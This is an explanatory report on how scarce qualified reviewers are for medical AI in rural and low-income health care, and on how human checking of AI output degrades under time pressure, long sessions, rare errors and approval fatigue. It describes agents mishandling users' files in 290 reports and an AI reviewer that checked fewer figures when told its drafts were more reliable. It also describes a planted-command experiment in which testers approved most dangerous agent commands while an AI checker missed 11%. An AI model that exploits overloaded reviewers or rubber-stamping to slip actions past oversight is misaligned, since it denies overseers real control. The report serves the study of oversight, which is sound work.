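# Scarce expert reviewers and the human oversight of AI systems

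## How scarce qualified reviewers are in rural and low-income health care

A clinician can check a medical AI system's recommendations before they affect a patient, and a hospital's own staff can test the system on local records before clinicians rely on it. Rural and low-income areas are short of people for both jobs. The shortage of clinicians is much better documented, because governments count doctors and project how many they will need. The only evidence on testing staff comes from surveys in which hospitals report whether anyone did the testing.

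### Physicians in the United States

The standard American projections of physician shortages come from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency. HRSA's *State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025* (2025) projects that the country will be short 141,160 full-time physicians in 2038. Advisory Board's *Which specialties will be hit hardest by the physician shortage?* (2026) reports that HRSA expects physician supply to meet 42% of demand in nonmetropolitan areas and 95% in metropolitan ones.

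Primary care accounts for half of the national physician shortage. HRSA's *State of the Primary Care Workforce, 2025* (2025) projects a shortage of 70,610 primary care physicians in 2038.

| Specialty | Demand met, metropolitan | Demand met, nonmetropolitan | National shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family medicine | 76% | 71% | 39,060 |
| General internal medicine | 87% | 47% | 20,660 |
| Paediatrics | 89% | 57% | 9,320 |
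| Geriatrics | 87% | 45% | 1,570 |
| All primary care | 83% | 61% | 70,610 |

Metropolitan areas are short 54,540 primary care doctors, most of the total shortage, because most people live there. Rural areas are short fewer doctors, but a larger share of the number they need, and that share varies a lot by specialty. Family physicians are nearly as available in rural areas as in cities, but internists and geriatricians are not. So if an AI tool suggests how to manage several chronic illnesses in an elderly rural patient, the doctor who checks the suggestion will probably be a family physician. In some places there may be no doctor to check it, since 7.2% of US counties had no primary care physician in 2023.

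The size of the present shortage depends on how it is measured. HRSA designates an area as short of primary care partly by whether it has at least one physician for every 3,500 residents. By December 2025 there were 8,466 such areas, 63% of them rural, with 92 million residents, and HRSA estimates that 15,628 more physicians would be enough to remove all the designations. But the designation does little to distinguish rural counties from others. The Commonwealth Fund, a health policy foundation, found that 92% of rural counties and 83% of other counties have it, as Missoula Current reported. The trend in physician numbers is more informative, with the number of family physicians in rural practice falling by 11% between 2017 and 2023, according to research described in *Rural Healthcare Hit by Steady Loss of Family Physicians* (Asser, 2025).

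### What "adequacy" measures

HRSA calls the percentages above "adequacy", meaning projected supply divided by projected demand, both in full-time equivalents of 40 hours a week. The previous edition, HRSA's *Physician Workforce* (2024), projected a supply of 949,360 and a demand of 1,136,490 in 2037, for an adequacy of 84% and a shortfall of 187,130.

The size of the estimated shortage depends heavily on how demand is defined. To estimate supply in its simulation model, HRSA (2025) starts with the American Medical Association's file of active physicians, drops those aged 75 and over, adds each year's newly trained doctors (34,201 in 2022–23) and removes those who retire or change career. To estimate demand, it builds a representative population for every county and predicts how many visits and hospital days those people will use, given their age, health, insurance and income. It then divides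 that care by the amount one physician in each specialty handles nationally to get the number of physicians needed.

HRSA sets demand in the starting year, 2023, equal to the number of physicians the country had, except in specialties where the existing shortfall had been estimated. Full adequacy in 2038 would therefore mean roughly the level of care people got in 2023, which is a lower bar than having enough physicians to meet a medical standard. In a separate scenario, HRSA estimates how many physicians the country would need if rural, minority and uninsured people used care as their better-served peers do.

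The model also counts demand where patients live and supply where doctors practise. A farmer who drives two hours to a city cardiologist adds to demand at home but uses supply in the city, so some of the 58% rural gap must be care that rural people receive elsewhere. The 42% figure therefore probably understates their access to treatment. It seems about right for AI oversight, because when a tool gives advice in a rural clinic, the cardiologist is still two hours away and can check that advice only if someone has arranged remote supervision.

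Forecasts of the national physician shortage vary widely. *The Complexities of Physician Supply and Demand*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), projects a shortage of between 13,500 and 86,000 physicians by 2036. *The National Physician Shortage* (2025) compares that range with HRSA's projection of 187,130 for 2037, more than double the AAMC's highest figure. The gap comes more from assumptions about the future than from the raw data, because HRSA takes its retirement ages and working hours from AAMC surveys. HRSA's headline projection assumes that doctors keep graduating at current rates. The AAMC added scenarios in which residency training, the hospital apprenticeship that every new US doctor must complete, grows by 1% a year, or about 16% over the 15-year projection. The AAMC also publishes a range across many scenarios, while HRSA leads with one.

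HRSA's projected national shortage of doctors has also changed, falling by a quarter from 187,130 in the 2024 edition to 141,160 in the 2025 edition, even though the target year moved a year later. Over the same revision, rural adequacy hardly changed, going from 40% to 42%, while metropolitan adequacy rose from 90% to 95%. Assessing who could check an AI system in a rural clinic doesn't require settling the dispute over the national total, because the national shortage could shrink much further without bringing doctors to the places that lack them.

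### Specialists

Many medical AI tools do specialist work, such as reading scans, tissue slides or photographs of the retina, and the radiologists, pathologists and ophthalmologists best able to catch their mistakes are scarce. In 2023, HRSA counted 33,776 radiologists, 17,815 ophthalmologists, 13,035 pathologists and 662 medical geneticists treating patients in the United States, compared with 297,979 primary care physicians. Becker's' *The physician shortage by specialty in 2038* lists HRSA's national adequacy figures as 72% for ophthalmology and 84% for pathology. Advisory Board reports projected surpluses in a few specialties, including 16% in emergency medicine and 12% in critical care and lung medicine, so the departments that respond to AI sepsis alerts may be better staffed, at least in cities.

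HRSA's figures also suggest that in 2038 rural areas will have roughly 35% of the physicians they need outside primary care, well below the 61% for primary care. Today's Hospitalist reports a national gap of 12% of demand for that year. Combined with the 42% and 95% regional figures, that implies that nonmetropolitan areas will need about 155,000 full-time physicians, or 13% of national demand, and have about 65,000. Subtracting primary care, with a demand of around 41,000 and a supply of around 25,000, leaves a demand for about 114,000 other physicians and a supply of about 40,000. The estimate relies on rounded percentages, and the caveat about patients who travel applies more strongly here because people travel further for a specialist than for a family doctor.

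Generalists already fill part of the gap. Many rural populations are too small to support a full-time specialist, and HRSA found in 2017 Medicare claims that rural general surgeons do work that specialist surgeons would do in a city. General surgeons did 69% of the upper digestive endoscopy performed by surgeons of all kinds in rural areas and 55% in urban ones, weighted by the time the work takes. A rural hospital that bought an AI system to spot lesions during endoscopy would therefore be more likely than an urban one to have a generalist checking it. A general surgeon who does many endoscopies is experienced and may be an adequate reviewer, but it is hard to tell from a job title whether a reviewer could overrule the system on a difficult case.

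### Nurse practitioners and clinical officers

The physician shortage may not translate directly into a shortage of reviewers, mainly because of nurse practitioners, who are registered nurses with advanced training. Their number grew by 38.5% between 2020 and 2024, according to HRSA. For 2038, the agency projects a surplus of 72,910 nurse practitioners and 6,660 physician assistants. The total of 79,570 exceeds the projected shortage of 70,610 primary care physicians. Earlier projections for 2036, as summarised by the AAMC Research Institute, showed the same pattern, with a shortage of 68,020 primary care physicians and a surplus of 74,770 nurse practitioners.

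The national shortage in primary care disappears on paper if nurse practitioners count as qualified reviewers, but is unchanged if only physicians count. HRSA does not settle whether nurse practitioners should count. It notes that they and physician assistants deliver primary care but lack a physician's level of training and autonomy, and it expects them to ease the shortage only "to some degree". Whether a nurse practitioner is qualified presumably depends on the task. Checking an AI-drafted note against a visit the nurse practitioner has just conducted is different from judging an unusual diagnosis that the nurse practitioner would normally refer to someone else.

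The number of nurse practitioners is uncertain. HRSA's primary care report estimates that 374,970 worked in primary care in 2024, while its general workforce report, from the same month, counts 307,390 across all fields. The larger number comes from the profession's own association, and the smaller from federal employment statistics, which leave out the self-employed. A surplus projected from such counts should have a wide margin of error, and a national surplus would not mean that any particular county has enough nurse practitioners.

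Low-income countries have far fewer physicians per person. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 per 1,000 people, compared with about 3.9 in the wealthy countries of the OECD. Idaho, Mississippi and Oklahoma, the US states with the fewest doctors per person, have around 1.8 per 1,000, roughly six times the sub-Saharan figure. At 0.3 per 1,000, one physician serves more than 3,000 people for every kind of care, while the American shortage threshold is 3,500 people per physician for primary care alone.

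Where physicians are scarce, health systems rely on other clinicians. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma treat patients with no physician present. An AI tool in such a clinic has a human reviewer in the sense that a trained person reads its advice and decides whether to follow it. But the clinic may have adopted the tool to help with things that person was never taught. Researchers in Kenya have run a trial of AI advice among clinicians working in these conditions.

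### The staff who test AI on local patients

A model that performed well where it was developed can do worse in a hospital with different patients, equipment and record-keeping. Hospitals usually address this with a local accuracy check, in which staff run the model on the hospital's own patients and compare its output with what happened. The check gives the model's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it does not flag).

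This takes people who can extract and analyse the data. It also takes enough patients, and small hospitals cannot solve a shortage of patients by adding staff. To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within ten percentage points either way, at 95% confidence, a hospital needs about 61 patients who had the condition. A large city hospital may see that many sepsis cases in weeks, but a critical access hospital, the US designation for small, remote hospitals that receive special Medicare payments, has about 25 beds at most and could take a very long time to see as many.

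The best evidence on who does such checks comes from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey of hospitals' information technology. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal data brief (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), reports that the share of hospitals that had checked the accuracy of all or most of their models rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. The share that had checked at least a few rose from 80% to 82%. The survey's best-known figure for 2023 is lower, with 61% of hospitals checking accuracy locally, and comes from a *Health Affairs* study reported by MedTech Dive. Comparing that 61% with the 82% for 2024 overstates the progress, because the 82% includes hospitals that had checked only a few of their models. A further 15% of hospitals answered in 2024 that they did not know, although the survey goes to whoever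 knows most about the hospital's information technology.

Chang and colleagues also break down the results by hospital type. The accuracy and monitoring columns below cover only hospitals that use predictive AI, meaning models that estimate a patient's risk of outcomes such as sepsis or readmission.

| Type of hospital | Used predictive AI, 2024 | Checked accuracy of all or most models, 2023 | The same, 2024 | Monitored all or most models after launch, 2024 |
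|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 59% | 47% |
| All others | 80% | 63% | 74% | 61% |
| Independent | 37% | 44% | 41% | 38% |
| In a multi-hospital system | 86% | 66% | 76% | 62% |
| Rural | 56% | 57% | 60% | 51% |
| Urban | 81% | 65% | 75% | 62% |

Nearly all the improvement happened in larger, urban and system-owned hospitals. Critical access hospitals did not change, and independent hospitals got slightly worse. Belonging to a system seems to matter more than location, perhaps because one central team can test a model for every hospital in the group. System members also seem to have more in-house skill. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 55% of system members had developed some of their own models, compared with 23% of independents.

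The groups of hospitals that checked their predictive AI models least also used predictive AI least, so hospitals running largely unchecked models were about equally common in every group in 2024. Multiplying the share of hospitals that used predictive AI by the share of those users that had not checked most of their models gives about 22% of independent hospitals and 21% of system hospitals. The result is also about 21% for both critical access hospitals and all other hospitals.

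Generative AI, the kind that writes text, may upset that balance. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyses the 2025 survey and finds that 77% of hospitals use generative AI, mostly to draft notes from recorded consultations. The share using generative tools built into the electronic health record rose from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. After adjusting for other differences between hospitals, critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, but the gap for generative AI was only 3 points and not statistically significant. Small hospitals are catching up on adoption, but the paper reports no results on local evaluation, so it does not show whether their testing has kept pace.

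Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* that hospitals that thoroughly evaluated their predictive models locally were more likely to be planning to adopt generative AI in the following year than to be using it already. Among hospitals that had predictive models but did not consistently evaluate them, 28% had already adopted generative AI. This may reflect carelessness among the early adopters or caution among the rest, and we can't tell which from the survey.

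### Hours for review

None of these sources measures how much time anyone has to review AI output. A full-time equivalent in HRSA's model covers all of a physician's professional time, including teaching, research and administration, so even a county with enough physicians by this measure might have no time to spare for checking AI output. Almost half of primary care physicians reported burnout in 2023, and HRSA lists workload and clerical duties among common causes. Reviewing AI output adds to that workload unless the tool saves more time than the review takes.

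The AI questions in the American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) also omit staff time. They cover what share of a hospital's tools staff have evaluated and who is accountable for the evaluations. In 2024, 66% of hospitals using predictive AI named a dedicated committee and 74% named more than one accountable body. These answers don't show whether a hospital has a committee that meets quarterly or a full-time team of analysts. For 2026, the American Hospital Association (2026) has added a question on agentic AI, which it describes as able to "complete tasks autonomously", and gives a scheduling agent as its example.

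## How accuracy falls when each case gets less time

No survey records how many hours clinicians can spare for checking AI output, but suppose a reviewer has one hour for 240 outputs. Dividing the hour equally gives each output 15 seconds. If the reviewer spends two minutes on each instead, they can check only 30 outputs, or 12.5% of the total, and the other 210 go unread.

Suppose also, for illustration, that a 15-second look catches 10% of errors and a two-minute read catches 70%. Looking quickly at every output then catches 10% of all errors, while carefully reading a random eighth of the outputs catches 70% of the errors in that eighth, or 8.75% of the total. Both policies miss about nine errors in ten, so asking reviewers to be more careful does not make up for the missing hours. The 70% rate may be too high. When Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients,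 physicians caught only a quarter to a third of them, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

Whether reviewers should check every case quickly or a few carefully depends on how the chance of finding an error grows with time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a formula from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects. If an error takes κ minutes to find on average, a reviewer who checks for V minutes finds it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ). Each extra minute adds less to that probability than the one before. If κ is 100 seconds, two minutes of checking catches 70% of errors and 15 seconds catches 14%, so spreading the same time over more cases finds more errors, by a wider margin than in the example above.

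But the formula assumes that a reviewer can start finding errors at once. A clinician who needs 15 seconds to read the AI's advice and recall the patient will catch nothing in a 15-second look. That clinician would catch more errors by reading fewer cases properly, especially if they chose the risky ones.

### When outputs arrive faster than people can check them

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) writes the limit as a formula. If V outputs need review and each takes L minutes to review properly, reviewers can keep up only if V × L is no more than C, the minutes they have. In the example, C/(VL) is 0.125, so they have one-eighth of the time they need. If a share p of the outputs is wrong and reviewers catch a share d of the errors, then Vp(1 − d) errors escape and the institution finds out about only Vpd. If 5% of the 240 outputs are wrong, there are 12 errors an hour, and reviewers with a 10% catch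 rate find about one of them. A manager who counts the errors found would see about one an hour and might conclude that the system works well.

If reviewers refuse to skip outputs or hurry, and they check 30 of the 240 that arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 210 an hour. After an eight-hour day it reaches 1,680 outputs, or 56 hours of work, and it keeps growing until fewer outputs arrive or more people check them.

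Waits get long even before that point, because outputs arrive unevenly and a reviewer cannot use a quiet morning to check what will arrive in the afternoon. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with random arrivals and random review times, the average time from an output's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(capacity − arrivals) hours. If a reviewer can check 30 outputs an hour, that average is ten minutes when 24 arrive each hour and an hour when 29 do. A clinic that hires just enough reviewers for its average load will therefore have long delays.

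A clinic with too many AI outputs to review can delay reviewing them, let some through unread, or review each one less closely. Delay preserves accuracy and may be fine for a routine screening result, but not when the patient is already in the room. If the clinic skips some outputs, it can at least count them. Less careful review is the hardest to notice because every output is still logged as reviewed.

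People also seem to drift into shallower review. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who worked with AI said that when time was short, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output. They checked more when the stakes seemed high, so they were partly rationing their time sensibly. Review can also become shallower when AI agents act faster than anyone can follow. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers. Some overloaded reviewers stop examining outputs altogether, and even those who keep trying become less accurate.

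### Reading faster

Most of the evidence on reviewers who keep trying comes from radiology, where computers log each reading and a later scan or biopsy often reveals the right answer. The radiologists studied were mostly specialists in well-equipped hospitals, and most of them read images without AI, so applying the results to a clinical officer who checks AI advice in a rural clinic is an extrapolation.

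In the most direct experiment, five radiologists at a teaching hospital each read 12 abdominal CT scans at their usual speed and another 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at double speed. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but this was a pilot study, the difference was only ten misses, and the radiologists knew that nobody's treatment depended on the result.

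Studies of ordinary practice find much weaker links between speed and accuracy. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a study in which the 27 CT reports with errors had taken 25.8 minutes on average and the error-free controls 25.0 minutes. The study's 30 X-ray reports showed no significant difference either. *Computed tomographic colonography* compares radiologists across 4,862 bowel scans. Those who spent 16% longer on scans they judged normal found about 1% more polyps.

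These results conflict with the experiment less than they seem to. In practice, radiologists set their own pace and slow down for difficult scans, which they are also most likely to get wrong. This hides any harm from hurrying. The colonography readers also averaged half an hour per scan, so an extra five minutes may add little. Extra time improves accuracy much more for a reviewer who has only 15 seconds.

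### Busy days and long shifts

Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, studied radiologists' errors when workload determines how fast they work. They grouped 643 errors made by 16 brain and spine radiologists at one American academic centre between 2014 and 2020 by how many scans the radiologist read on the day of the error.

| Scans read in the shift | Errors found per 1,000 scans |
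|---|---|
| 19 or fewer | 1.34 |
| 20–28 | 1.88 |
| 29 or more | 2.60 |
| 67–90 | 3.03 |

The error rate per scan in shifts of 67–90 scans, a subset of the busiest group, was 2.26 times the rate in the quietest shifts (the paper's "226% higher" is a mistake). In shifts of 91 or more scans it was 2.07 times as high, but there were few such shifts. A radiologist who reads 80 scans also has about four times as many chances to make an error as one who reads 19, so the two effects multiply to about nine or ten times as many errors per shift.

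The size of the effect is uncertain. Ivanovic and colleagues chose the cut-off points that separated the groups best, which tends to exaggerate differences. They also did not adjust for shift length or the difficulty of the scans. Busy shifts may have had more simple scans, in which case the true effect would be larger. The hospital also found only a fraction of its errors, through corrected reports and by re-reading three random scans per shift.

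*Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy*, a much larger study, covers 2.9 million examinations by a company whose radiologists read scans remotely, with 4,294 major errors. Shifts that contained an error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts. This gap is not evidence that accuracy falls with volume, because a shift with more examinations is more likely to contain an error even if accuracy never changes. Shift sizes varied so much (a standard deviation of 60) that, with a constant error rate per examination, the average error would occur in a shift of about 121 examinations.

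The timing of the errors is better evidence. They peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours of work, which suggests tiredness unless the radiologists also read far more scans in those hours. Working at night alone does not seem to cause a decline. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* examined 8,338 emergency reports by 14 junior doctors. Their seniors corrected 25.1% of the daytime reports and 21.9% of the night-time ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and the juniors wrote fewer reports per hour at night.

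Pharmacists would be a closer parallel to AI oversight because they check orders that someone else wrote, but the evidence on their workload is limited. *Identifying dispensing errors in pharmacies in a medical science school*, from Trinidad, found errors in 1.2% of prescriptions at an inpatient pharmacy and 2.6% at a crowded outpatient one, where at most four pharmacists served about 254 patients in eight hours, but the two pharmacies also differed in other ways. In *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, a third of the Nebraska pharmacists surveyed said they had been involved in an error in the past six months, and they mostly blamed workload and rushing. *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists* found no link at a Chinese hospital between error rates and the workload of the doctors who wrote the prescriptions, but it did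 not measure the workload of the pharmacists who checked them.

### Attention over a long session

Psychologists have believed since the Second World War that people get worse at spotting things the longer they watch for them, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Norman Mackworth reproduced the decline by having Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two steps instead of one.

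The signal in those tasks lasted only a moment, whereas a mammogram, like most AI output, stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the decline still occurs in such work, using English screening records for more than a million women. The 360 experts who read the mammograms chose their own pace and breaks. Their sensitivity did not change over as many as 200 women in a row. Their time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, with most of the reduction among women who did not have cancer.

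Norwegian screening data look less reassuring. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings and estimated that sensitivity fell from 88.6% at the tenth mammogram in a batch to 85.9% at the 150th and 82.4% at the 300th. False alarms also fell, and the median reading time dropped from 35 seconds at the tenth mammogram to 23 seconds at the 150th. The faster reading explained only about 17% of the decline in cancers found. Each mammogram had two readers, and the researchers counted a cancer as missed by one only if the other flagged it, whereas the English study also counted cancers that appeared within three years of screening.

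Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that in both countries the experts became less willing to call a mammogram suspicious as they went on. The English readers took longer over each case, so they may have been able to speed up without missing more cancers. The researchers also describe a study of 22 airport baggage screeners that fits this explanation, in which detection declined over a session only when bags arrived quickly. Laboratory studies of radiologists fit it too. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* reports a re-analysis in which the largest decline came in a set of 100 chest CT scans with limited time for each.

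A reviewer who can pause may therefore be able to check AI output for an hour or two without becoming less accurate. Someone who watches an AI agent act in real time is more like the radar operator and probably needs shorter sessions.

### Why errors are harder to find when they are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images for a target that was present in 50%, 10% or 1% of them. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* gives the share of targets they missed, which can be used to calculate the number of misses per 1,000 images.

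| Images with a target | Targets missed | Targets per 1,000 images | Misses per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 500 | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 100 | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 10 | 3 |

If AI errors behave like these targets, reviewers would catch a smaller share of them as the AI improves. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% would lower the catch rate from 84% to 70%, so the number of errors that escape review would fall about fivefold rather than tenfold.

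The effect also appears among experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 breast radiologists. They spread these over nine months so that only about 1% of all cases had cancer, and no radiologist reported noticing the additions. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one laboratory session of about three hours, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists.

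Other differences between the clinic and the laboratory, besides the share of cases with cancer, may explain some of the gap. But the radiologists presumably cared more about patients they believed were real, which should have made them more accurate in the clinic. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20% against 27%, not a significant difference), which fits the usual explanation that people who expect to find nothing stop searching sooner and dismiss ambiguous signs. Finding an error in AI advice often requires reasoning rather than visual search, and it is unknown whether the effect is as large for that kind of task.

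Giving people more time may not help much with the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce it. Forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together both failed. The only thing that helped was an occasional burst of images in which targets were common, with feedback on the answers, but this also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, from January 2026, still calls the effect "particularly stubborn and difficult to mitigate".

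Extra reviewers don't always help either. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, re-analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If most people get a case wrong, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

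Epping and colleagues then tested a remedy on a commercial platform where people label medical images. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed cancerous cells. The platform mixes in images with known answers and tells people whether they labeled them correctly. The researchers made either 20% or 50% of these feedback images cancerous, and people missed fewer of the cancerous images that needed labels when the share was 50%. Planting known errors among AI outputs might keep reviewers alert in a similar way, but every planted error takes up review time.

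A well-informed reviewer has another reason to check less as an AI improves. In Lijo's model, one more minute of checking is worthwhile only while the chance that a draft contains an undiscovered error exceeds κ/(c − R), where c is the number of minutes lost later to an error that escapes and R is the number needed to fix one found in time. With κ at 5, c at 600 and R at 10, that threshold is 0.85%. The reviewer should then check each draft for about 12 minutes if the AI gets 10% of them wrong, and for about 4 minutes if it gets 2% wrong. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A better AI therefore saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the share of drafts that go out with errors until its own error rate drops below 0.85%, at which point checking is no longer worthwhile.

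That prediction is more pessimistic than Wolfe's figures, where misses did fall as targets became rarer. In the model, trusting an AI too much also lets more errors through. A reviewer who believes that 1% of drafts are wrong when the real rate is 10% would check each for less than a minute, and 8.5% of all drafts would go out wrong. Lijo tested this only on an AI reviewer, which checked briefs containing nine figures each. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their real error rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the real rate.

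### Reading with AI

Radiologists spend less time on mammograms where an AI has found nothing. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, published in 2025, their median reading time was 16 seconds for mammograms the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds for those it had left unclassified. They spent 99 seconds on cases that set off the "safety net", an alert about a suspicious mammogram. This seems a reasonable use of scarce time, because the paper estimates that screening would have found 16.7% more cancers than screening without AI even if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal.

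The danger is that radiologists spend the least time on the cancers that the AI misses. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a laboratory study with 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI had missed a cancer. Radiologists working alone found 71% of those cancers, and radiologists who saw the AI's output found 39%. These results are compatible with the nationwide figures, because an AI that misses few cancers can increase the total found even if radiologists catch fewer of the ones it misses. But the laboratory set contained far more AI errors than a radiologist would see in a normal day. If the prevalence effect applies, the drop in detection of these cancers could be larger in practice.

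The wording of the AI's message can reduce the harm. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, had students look for simulated cancers in 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained one. A computer gave the right answer two-thirds of the time. The students relied on it too much and missed more cancers when it failed. They did better when it gave a firm message that a cancer was present and no message otherwise than when it also labelled the remaining mammograms as clear.

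Another remedy tested in the laboratory is to have people search the image themselves before they see the computer's marks. *The optimal use of computer aided detection* found that this reduced misses. The AI then saves no time on the first look, so this approach suits places with reviewers to spare. Even without that step, the time saved can be small. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a 2026 review, cites a hospital study in which AI shortened the reading of chest X-rays by 1.5 seconds each, and only when it had found nothing wrong. Over four months and 18,680 X-rays, that freed 7.8 hours among 11 radiologists, or about 43 minutes each.

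## Rubber-stamping and approval fatigue

Rubber-stamping is when a reviewer approves one output after another without examining any of them closely enough to notice an error. The risk is greatest with a human in the loop, where an AI output takes effect only after a person approves it. As the number of requests increases, people tend to look at each one less carefully, which security researchers call approval fatigue.

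Reviewers can easily fall into the habit of rubber-stamping. Suppose an AI agent asks permission for each thing it does, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who spends 15 seconds reading each request will read for about four hours per dangerous one, while a reviewer who approves everything finishes much sooner and is still right 999 times in 1,000. Refusing also takes more effort than approving, because the work stops and the reviewer has to decide what should happen instead. Refusing a harmless request stalls the task immediately, but the damage from approving a harmful one may appear weeks later or in someone else's work, so reviewers get little feedback that would teach them to read more carefully.

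Rubber-stamping long predates AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites older research in which few users paid attention to the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when these looked like familiar boilerplate. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. How closely participants checked an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was and how much time they had. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

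### What an approval rate can show

A high approval rate does not prove that people are rubber-stamping, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose a share p of requests is dangerous, and reviewers refuse a share d of the dangerous requests and a share w of the harmless ones. They then approve 1 − pd − (1 − p)w of all requests. If p is 0.1% and w is 2.9%, reviewers who catch every dangerous request approve 97.0% and reviewers who catch none approve 97.1%, a difference too small to distinguish the two groups.

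Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which requests were dangerous. Experts can re-examine a sample of past decisions, as researchers have done with drug-safety alerts. A more direct method is to insert known errors into the stream of requests and record how many the reviewer stops.

### Anthropic's test with a planted command

The largest such test of approvals for an AI agent appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, and by default it used to ask permission for most of them. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for most individual and team plans, so that an AI model checks each action instead. The company published the test as part of its case for the change.

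A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The model checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

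Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring a tester's approval as well as the checker's would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the checker caught but only 5% of those it missed.

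The testers also got worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the checker's refusal rate stayed flat. This decline looks like approval fatigue, but it accounts for only a small part of the failure, since testers as alert as they were at the start would still have approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their own work, or they may not have understood the commands. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

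There is some evidence that people often can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of AI agents mishandling users' files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval request gave too little information, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without review, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session.

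The experiment's design could have biased the result in either direction. Testers had no code of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than a developer would be with a company's database, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 13.6% catch rate could mean that everyone catches about one in seven or that a few people catch nearly all of them. For the same reason, the decline from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points, not the same people over time. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the position of the planted command at random. If it didn't, people who clicked quickly might have been overrepresented among those who had already seen 50 requests. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless requests the testers and the checker refused during the experiment,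 so their catch rates can't be compared with how often each interrupted harmless work.

None of this seems likely to close a gap of 75 percentage points, although the catch rate could be quite different among developers working on their own projects. In a post about the results, the programmer Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the checker would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

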